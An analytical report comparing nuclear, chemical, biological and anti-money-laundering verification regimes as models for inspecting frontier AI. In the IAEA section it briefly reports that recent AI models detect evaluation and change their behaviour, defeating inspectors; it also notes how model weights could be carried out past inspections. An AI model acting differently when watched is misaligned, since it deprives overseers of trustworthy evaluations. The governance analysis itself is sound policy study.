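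### How many items to check

Much nuclear material sits in containers that inspectors can count, and they can save time by measuring a random sample. The sample size is approximately:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of items, d is the number the state has falsified, and β is the risk inspectors will accept of missing all d. If they check n items, each falsified item has a chance of about 1 − n/N of escaping, and the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

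Suppose a store has 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. The state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg, so d = 4. If inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing all four, n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 43.8, so they must check 44 containers.

The number of containers inspectors must check depends heavily on how much each one holds. If each held 8 kg, the state would need to empty only one, and inspectors would have to check 90. If each held half a kilogram, the state would need to empty 16, so 14 checks would be enough. The state could instead take 80 grams from each of the 100 containers, which a quick measurement would probably miss. Inspectors therefore also measure a few containers very precisely. Three of these checks would be more than enough, since every container would be missing material.

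All of this assumes that the state has put every container on the list.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found none of Iraq's declared nuclear material missing. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to accept much more intrusive inspections. These revealed that Iraq had spent years secretly learning to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had no right to enter. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries taking enrichment equipment away.

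Iraq had also planned to build a bomb from the declared, highly enriched fuel of its research reactors before inspectors noticed the fuel was missing. Inspectors visited every six months, which was too rare to meet the goal of detecting missing fuel within one month.

The IAEA responded in two main ways. From 1992, it asked states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule had normally required them to submit the design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. In 1997, the IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that is optional for states. Those that accept it must describe their whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces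 of uranium or plutonium.

The extra powers in the Additional Protocol let the IAEA reach the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, it can conclude at most that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states in its report on 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. Three decades after the reform, that is about two in five of the states with safeguards. The IAEA cannot draw any conclusion about some states with little or no nuclear material, because they still have an outdated agreement that exempts them from most checks.

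### North Korea

In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. IAEA laboratories analysed samples and found signs that it had separated plutonium several times. The inspectors asked to visit two sites where they suspected the country was hiding waste. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. The Board referred the case to the Security Council the following month.

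A 1994 deal with the United States persuaded North Korea to stay in the treaty and freeze its plutonium production. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had detected the false declaration within months, using a few samples. This gave other governments 13 years' warning of the test, but they never found a response that worked. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" as one of the agency's priorities.

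### Iran

An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment work in 2002. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in 2006. A 2015 agreement with six powers limited Iran's enrichment and added inspections, but the United States left it in 2018.

In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors used the Additional Protocol to visit three places that Iran had never declared, and they found man-made uranium particles at all three, as the IAEA's director general told the Board. Ordinary accounting would have missed the particles because Iran had left these places out of its accounts. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

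On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's years of failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

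The IAEA estimated that on the day of the first attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. About 42 kg of uranium at that level contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so Iran had roughly ten. The timeliness goal for this material is one month, as the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in July 2025. Seventeen months after the attacks, inspectors had still not seen it. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge". This means that inspectors no longer have an unbroken record from seals, cameras and visits. If they return, they will have to count the surviving material again and work out what happened to the rest.

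Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It has also asked the IAEA to keep information about its programme confidential, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for it. The IAEA replies that Iran's agreement remains in force and that inspectors could return at short notice.

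The dispute has continued despite an interim accord that the United States and Iran signed in June 2026. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the accord gave inspectors access, but two days earlier an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans to let them in (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT (PressTV, 2026, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*). If it passed, Iran would be the second country to leave, after North Korea.

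Before the war, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, which is impressive in a hostile country. But a government that expects an attack may now think that declaring its facilities only helps its enemies choose targets. Countries might have the same worry about AI if they had to declare their largest data centres, although satellites can already see most of these.

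### The case for an IAEA for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body like the IAEA for superintelligence, and researchers have since worked out what one might do. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would promote research and share AI's benefits while checking that members regulated frontier developers properly. It would grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, which would first test models together, then agree on safeguards, monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres.

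Belfield mainly argues that frontier AI depends more on physical infrastructure than it appears to. Training the largest models takes enormous, expensive data centres full of specialised chips, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each item on the list of nuclear-related goods subject to export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

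The UN AI Advisory Body was more doubtful in its final report. It noted that nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and that states control much of what a country needs to develop it. "AI" is a vague term that covers a very wide range of uses, and companies hold many of the most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are also "expensive to build and difficult to hide", and the group expected AI weapons to be neither.

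Belfield's argument answers part of this, because training a frontier model is expensive and hard to hide. But it does not cover what happens after training. If a spy copies a model's weights, the developer still has the original, so the accounting equation still gives zero. Inspectors could count chips, which are physical objects, but they could not use the same method to find out who has the model.

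A significant quantity for AI would also be harder to define. Governments have used a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations as a rough sign that a model might be dangerous. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little over the decades, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Belfield accepted that the proposal would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

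Recent AI models can detect that someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argued that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this, so an inspector could have complete access to a model and still reach the wrong conclusion. This problem has no real counterpart in nuclear safeguards, because plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

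The objection about private companies seems weaker, because private firms also own many nuclear plants and the IAEA handles this through agreements with their governments.

### What the analogy is good for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many treat the IAEA as a model, but most of those also stress its limits. Besides the problems above, they mention the speed of AI development, the lack of any shared alarm comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima, and the IAEA's trouble with enforcement. Several authors would combine features of different organisations rather than copy one.

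Hatz defends the analogy anyway, because it can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Nuclear history gives researchers concepts for analysing rivalry between powerful states, shows them what has failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study the IAEA, but they do little to show that a similar agency would work for AI.

Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verify nuclear arms control, gives the more direct reply in Hatz's review. He argued that checking an AI treaty might become no harder than the nuclear checks that have already succeeded, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. That is plausible, but Iraq's case suggests that inspectors would also need the right to look beyond declared data centres. The Additional Protocol covers research as well as nuclear material. An equivalent rule for AI would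 probably require companies to disclose some of the training methods they most want to protect.

### Benefits in exchange for inspection

States accepted nuclear inspections for the benefits as well as out of fear. The UN AI Advisory Body calls the arrangement a "grand bargain", in which countries could share in nuclear energy, medicine and agriculture if they guaranteed not to build weapons. One early part of the plan, a common pool of nuclear fuel, never worked as intended. But exporters usually refuse to sell reactors and fuel to a country without safeguards, which gives countries that want them a practical reason to accept safeguards.

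This may be partly true even of Iran. Thirteen of its declared facilities escaped damage in the attacks of June 2025. The IAEA stopped its remaining inspections when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and since then Iran has let inspectors back into only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium. Iran may be protecting its fuel supply, or it may have chosen Bushehr because an ordinary power plant is the least sensitive site it could open.

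Belfield's equivalent for AI is access to advanced chips, which countries could import only if the new agency had certified their regulation. *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz also reviews, combines the same kind of restriction with a promise to regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits widely. This might well persuade a country that wants to build large data centres but has no chip industry.

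A country that only wants to use AI has less reason to sign, because it can already buy access to foreign models or download models whose weights are public without admitting inspectors. An AI agency would have to offer something better, such as a guarantee that suppliers would not cut the country off in a political dispute.

Chips are also a weak incentive for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, because American companies design the leading AI chips and China is building its own industry. The NPT's strictest requirements apply to countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency that left the United States and China alone would miss most frontier developers. Hatz cites research by Boudreaux and colleagues on the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. In their account, the Soviet Union rejected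 the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the NPT became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from acquiring them.

That suggests a different bargain for the United States and China, in which each would accept inspectors in return for learning what the other was doing, and neither would need to be offered technology. But each would first have to decide that limiting its rival's AI was worth accepting limits on its own. Boudreaux and colleagues thought this unlikely until the two countries shared some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

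## How chemical weapons inspections protect trade secrets, and why biological weapons have none

An AI inspectorate would spend much of its time inside private companies with valuable secrets, as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has since 1997. The OPCW carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The Convention has 193 member states, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. The Biological Weapons Convention is 22 years older and has almost as many members, but it has no inspectors.

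OPCW inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary factories, because many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, inks and pesticides.

### Which factories count

The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. Companies report their yearly amounts to a national authority, which passes them to the OPCW.

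| Category | Example | Declare above | Routine inspection above | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 g, for research or medicine | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, for plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
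| Other organic chemicals | Many | 200 tonnes; 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

A company that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year therefore has to declare it but will not receive a routine visit, while a company that makes 250 tonnes might receive one.

The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The 200 inspections took place in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 but warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing them. It plans 241 for 2027, and the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties* welcomed the return to that number.

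Inspections cover only a small share of declared sites each year. In 2013, 80 countries had declared a total of 5,382 industrial sites. If the total is similar today, inspectors making 200 visits a year would need about 27 years to visit every site once, although they visit the riskier ones more often.

The ban covers far more than the chemicals on the schedules. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is not on the schedules. The OPCW's director-general replied that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon. An AI treaty could copy this design by banning certain purposes broadly and listing a small number of activities to inspect.

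### What inspectors may see

The treaty binds companies through national law. An Australian act, for instance, requires permits for scheduled chemicals and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment or give false information (Australian Government, 1994). It also provides for facility agreements, which set out in advance how inspections of a particular site will work.

A company normally gets at least 48 hours' notice before a routine visit to its Schedule 2 plant, and the inspectors can stay for up to four days. They check whether the declared amounts are plausible and whether the plant is making anything on Schedule 1. They do not need to know who the customers are or which catalyst makes the process profitable.

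States can classify the information they give the OPCW at one of three levels of secrecy. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave, and a commission of people nominated by member states can hear disputes about leaks.

A site can also hide things from inspectors during a visit, which is called managed access. The rules are most detailed for inspections that follow an accusation. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a copy of part of the treaty, lists what the host may do. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors pick a random share of the buildings instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it hid is unrelated to the suspected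 violation, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting someone look in from the doorway.

Suppose a company has covered a reactor because its shape would reveal a new process. Inspectors could wipe the outlet pipe and set their instrument to report only whether the sample contains a listed chemical or its breakdown products, so they would learn almost nothing else.

Britain tested this at its own government sites. In *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002), a British official reports learning that "no building is so sensitive that some form of access cannot be provided". But hosts needed to prepare carefully, and inspectors grew suspicious when staff seemed too helpful.

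A guilty government can abuse managed access by claiming to be protecting secrets. The treaty forbids this, but inspectors cannot force their way in. They can only record in their report how much access they got.

### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits cover only declared sites, but any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* reproduces the procedure. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Stopping one requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so an accused state cannot block an inspection by itself or with only a few allies.

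The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then take 36 hours to bring them to the site and another 72 to negotiate the perimeter, so they may wait 108 hours after landing to get in. During most of this time, the country has to log vehicles leaving the site.

No member has ever used this right. Tucker gives three likely reasons: governments weigh the political consequences of accusing another state, want to protect their intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. The concern about sources arises partly because the rules require an accuser to provide the information behind its suspicion.

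Accusing a guilty state can also help it, because it could present an inspection that found nothing as proof of innocence. Inspectors have only 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more, and Tucker thought they were more likely to find a pattern of anomalies than filled shells.

Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that the OPCW had resolved many shortcomings through informal clarification and technical help, so members had less need for challenge inspections, its harshest tool. But this does not explain why members didn't request them over accusations that stayed unresolved. By 2002, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection.

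The failure to request a challenge inspection in Syria is even harder to explain. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. That would have tested the right to request one, but might not have achieved much more. An OPCW fact-finding team was already on its way to Douma, and security problems kept it from the site of the attack until a week after the strikes.

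### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave them up within a year. The OPCW has also confirmed that all 27 declared production facilities were destroyed (*Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026).

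The declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts identified 26 unresolved issues in it, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. More than 100 other locations may have been involved in the programme.

Meanwhile, chemical attacks continued in Syria. The International Peace Institute (2017) noted that the OPCW's fact-finding mission there could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but had no mandate to identify the attacker. A joint UN and OPCW team had that mandate until November 2017, when it expired after Russia vetoed an extension in the Security Council. In June 2018, OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

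In its first report, published in April 2020, the new team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. OPCW staff had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By January 2026, the team had published five reports on seven attacks, attributing six to Syrian government forces and one to Islamic State. Syria and Russia repeatedly denied the government's involvement at the time, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

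As in the nuclear regime, experts find the facts and governments judge them. In July 2020, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose any others it still had and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Newsday reported that no member had received such a sanction before.

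The penalty came four years after the attacks and was mild. Abdulghany explains in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit papers. The regime gave no sign of changing its behavior, and the OPCW got real cooperation only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

Syria's new government has opened sites, handed over tens of thousands of documents and, in June 2026, amended the declaration. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In late November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

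Even a government that welcomes inspectors can lose evidence. In January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked the Syrian authorities to leave the cylinders in place, but when they arrived, officials told them the cylinders were gone. The officials then said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

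Members restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The original terms would have required Syria to resolve these first, and Abdulghany describes how the members created an exception. The exception seems a sensible reward for cooperation, but it also shows that governments decide the conditions for readmission at the time.

The 2018 decision strained the OPCW. Trapp wrote that the organization's system for managing violations had worked well until the attacks in Syria and the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury, England, divided the members, who then argued over whether naming attackers was wise or even legal. The power to name attackers remains limited to Syria. In March 2026, the director-general said of allegations from Sudan's civil war that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative". Under a similar rule, an AI agency's inspectors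 might have to wait for a government to complain before acting on credible reports of a violation.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Its negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union opposed them and many governments thought germs had little military use. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes. The treaty's support unit has about four staff. Members are supposed to file yearly reports on their laboratories and vaccine plants, but only about half do, and nobody checks the contents.

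The Soviet Union took advantage of this. After joining, it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a network of nominally civilian institutes. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

From 1995, members negotiated a protocol that would have added an inspectorate. The chairman's 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some production plants. Staff of a new organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen sites with two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided what they saw. States could also have requested investigations of suspicious outbreaks or facilities.

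In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft and said redrafting could not fix it. The US delegation argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme, because a plant that makes vaccines can also make weapons and a small team can clean it quickly. It also thought visits would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence work. The other members could have gone ahead without the United States, but chose not to.

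Supporters replied that the draft already used managed access and that the chemical industry tolerated more intrusive visits. This reply is only partly convincing, because a few cells of a drug company's production strain can be enough to grow more of it. A stolen sample could therefore harm a company far more than an inspector's brief look at a chemical reactor. But the random visits would not have included compulsory sampling.

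Supporters argued that inspections did not have to catch all cheating to be useful, since a violator would need a cover story that survived questions. Iraq's case supports both sides. UN inspectors visited its Al Hakam plant in 1991 and could not prove that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. In 1995, they noticed from paperwork that Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use, and Iraq then admitted to having produced biological weapons. But those inspectors had years of access and the backing of sanctions, whereas the protocol offered visits of about two days.

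The two American objections also conflict. Inspectors with enough access to catch a careful cheat would see more secrets. The US delegation had pressed for limits on the visits and later called the visits too weak.

Members tried again in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the Convention, including on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree on a package that would have created a scientific advisory body and continued the talks on verification. It was due to finish by the end of 2025 and was still negotiating that August. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with an "AI verification system", but did not explain how it would work. No inspectorate has followed, and the next review conference is due by the end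 of 2027.

### Which one AI resembles

While a company is training a frontier model, AI looks more like chemistry. Once the model exists, it looks more like biology.

Thresholds in tonnes work for chemical weapons because an arsenal takes tonnes of material. Belfield argued that training a frontier model takes a similarly conspicuous amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal for limiting large training runs partly on the chemical weapons regime.

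They also propose that experts regularly revise the compute limit, because better algorithms would otherwise make it obsolete. The chemical regime has little experience with such revisions. Its members first changed the schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, to add the type of nerve agent used in Salisbury. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that the compute used for frontier models has been doubling about every six months.

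A finished model is more like a germ culture, because one copy can be used to make any number of others. The rules for challenge inspections would do little to stop anyone from removing it. Inspectors can check vehicles leaving a site but not people, and an employee could carry out even a large model on a drive in a pocket or send it over a network. A host can also keep inspectors out for up to 108 hours, which would be more than enough time to delete logs, whereas chemical residues can survive a hurried cleaning.

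Dual use is a problem for all three technologies, but AI is again closer to biology. Sarin has almost no innocent use, so finding it in a factory nearly proves a violation. A fermenter that grows a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a model that finds software flaws can help defenders or attackers, so an inspector has to judge what people intend to do with legal equipment.

The comparison with AI is most mixed on private ownership. Chemical companies accepted inspections partly because the treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and partly because inspectors can look for a known substance without learning how the plant makes everything else. Inspectors checking how many chips an AI company used could work similarly. Inspectors checking whether a model is dangerous might need its weights or training methods, which the company wants to protect just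 as a drug company wants to protect its production strains. But AI has an advantage over both industries because it has so few frontier developers. An agency making 200 visits a year could visit each of ten companies 20 times.

OPCW inspectors began work in 1997 with methods of chemical analysis that laboratories had used for decades. Ansari rated 20 hardware-based ways of governing AI and found that those a treaty would need most, such as chips that securely record how much computation they perform, were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. Unless governments started with cruder checks, an AI treaty signed now could go years without any way to verify compliance, as the Biological Weapons Convention has for its first fifty years.

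## How financial regulators secure compliance without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international rules against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income). It has no founding treaty and no inspectors with the right of entry that treaties give nuclear and chemical inspectors. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other states. It has only about 40 members, but FATF (2025) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its wider network. Governments follow its standards largely because a bad assessment can make it harder for their banks and companies to do business abroad.

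### From a bank's suspicion to a foreign investigator

Suppose a small furniture importer usually receives about €20,000 a month, then one day receives €900,000 from a foreign company and sends the money on within hours. The importer's bank has to ask who owns the business and what the payment was for. If it suspects that the money comes from crime, it must file a suspicious transaction report with its country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyses these reports. The bank does not have to prove a crime or know which crime it might be.

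FATF's standards require countries to protect a bank from lawsuits if it reports a suspicious transaction in good faith, and to forbid it from warning the customer. The country's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, can combine ones that mean little separately. One bank might see only money reaching an importer, while another sees the same money arriving at a property company. If the pattern looks criminal, the unit passes its analysis to the police, who have to gather their own evidence for a trial.

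The foreign company's records are abroad, so the units also exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network founded in 1995 that has more than 170 member units and runs a secure messaging system. A unit can ask a foreign counterpart what it knows about a company, or send a warning without being asked. The recipient needs the sender's consent before passing the information on or using it for another purpose.

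Egmont can also exclude a unit that breaks its rules. It suspended Nigeria's unit in 2017 over concerns that confidential information was leaking and that the unit was not independent of the anti-corruption agency that housed it. Nigeria passed a law to make the unit independent, and Egmont lifted the suspension in 2018.

The system's main weakness is the number of reports. American banks and other firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of the reports filed in the EU. Banks have good reason to report too much, because regulators rarely punish them for sending useless reports but can impose large penalties for poor monitoring. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after American prosecutors found that it had failed to monitor trillions of dollars of transactions.

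Some of the 90 per cent of reports that nobody investigates still have value, because an old report can become useful when a second one names the same person. But analysts can easily overlook an important report among millions. American regulators have proposed concentrating on "significant or systemic" failures at banks instead of isolated technical ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). This might partly solve the problem by making banks less afraid to leave a doubtful case unreported.

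### How governments assess one another

FATF's 40 Recommendations set out the laws and powers a country should have, including a requirement that banks report suspicious transactions. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other governments check whether a country has adopted each Recommendation, and grade its technical compliance from compliant to non-compliant. They also grade its effectiveness as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether it convicts money launderers and stops criminals from hiding behind shell companies.

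*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. A team of about five people includes at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement specialist. They study the country's documents, spend about ten working days there, and then have at least 27 weeks to draft the report and argue over it with the government. The plenary, a meeting of FATF's members, decides the final wording.

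FATF publishes two lists of weak performers and updates them in February, June and October. Banks in a black-listed country can lose their correspondent banks, which hold accounts for foreign banks and make payments for them. A small bank in Yangon, for example, needs a correspondent to send dollars to New York.

| | Grey list | Black list |
|---|---|---|
| Formal name | Jurisdictions under increased monitoring | High-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action |
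| Who is on it | Countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by set dates | Countries with serious weaknesses that have made too little progress |
| What FATF asks of other countries | To consider its findings when they assess risk | To check transactions more closely and, in the worst cases, take countermeasures such as ending correspondent relationships |
| After the October 2026 plenary | 18 jurisdictions | Iran, North Korea and Myanmar |

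The grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). In October, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Finanssivalvonta's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, adds that FATF criticised Vietnam's slow progress and will consider "next steps" if Vietnam does not improve by the next plenary. National regulators pass these decisions on to banks. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit, told American institutions to take the decisions into account.

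FATF does rely on treaties in one respect, because it expects countries to ratify and apply UN conventions against organised crime and terrorist financing. It refuses to suspend countermeasures against Iran until Iran does so properly. FATF could therefore build on obligations that most governments had already accepted, whereas an equivalent body for AI would have to agree on far more of its rules from the beginning.

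### South Africa from evaluation to removal

Evaluators visited South Africa in October and November 2019, and FATF published their report in October 2021. South Africa fell short on 20 of the 40 Recommendations and scored no better than moderate on any of the 11 outcomes. Under the rules at the time, 20 failures were enough to make a country a candidate for the grey list, but the country first had a year to improve.

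South Africa passed two laws in December 2022 that corrected many of the technical failures. FATF put the country on the grey list anyway on 24 February 2023, with an action plan of 22 items. Two years later, the National Treasury announced in *Treasury on Financial Action Task Force progress update* (2025) that South Africa had completed or largely completed 20 of them. The remaining two concerned investigations and prosecutions for complex money laundering and terrorist financing.

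South Africa finished the reforms by June 2025, and reviewers came in July to check that they were working and would last, according to SAnews' *Cabinet welcomes South Africa's removal from FATF greylist* (2025). FATF removed the country from its greylist on 24 October 2025, 32 months after listing it and six years after the first visit.

Parliament could change the laws within months, but prosecutors needed years to build difficult cases. If FATF had assessed only the laws, South Africa might have escaped the list without prosecuting many more launderers.

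### What grey-listing does to a country

FATF says that banks should not cut off whole groups of customers because a country is on the grey list. Many seem to do so anyway. A bank has to spend more on checking payments from a listed country and risks a large fine if it misses something, so a small market may no longer be worth serving.

The best-known estimate of the damage from grey-listing comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. It uses quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 from 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, of which FATF had grey-listed 28. Because a badly run country might lose foreign investment with or without a listing, the estimate has to allow for other causes. The paper had 2,842 candidate variables for this, including exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest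 rates.

Kida and Paetzold chose among these with lasso, a statistical method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They ran it once to predict capital inflows and again to predict grey-listing, then put every variable that either run kept into an ordinary regression along with the listing itself. Foreign capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP in the period from three quarters before a listing to three quarters after it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5.

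Because the figures are shares of quarterly GDP, a country with an annual GDP of $400 billion would lose about $7.6 billion of inflows per quarter. Only about a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. The estimate rests on few cases, since the quarters around a listing made up about 0.7 per cent of the observations. With a window of only one quarter on each side of a listing, it drops to 4.8 per cent of quarterly GDP.

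In their working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui found a much smaller effect. Their data covered 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and some series ran to 2024. Inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $1.3 to $2.6 billion per quarter in the same example. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when FATF published the list. Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because correspondent relationships take longer to rebuild than to end.

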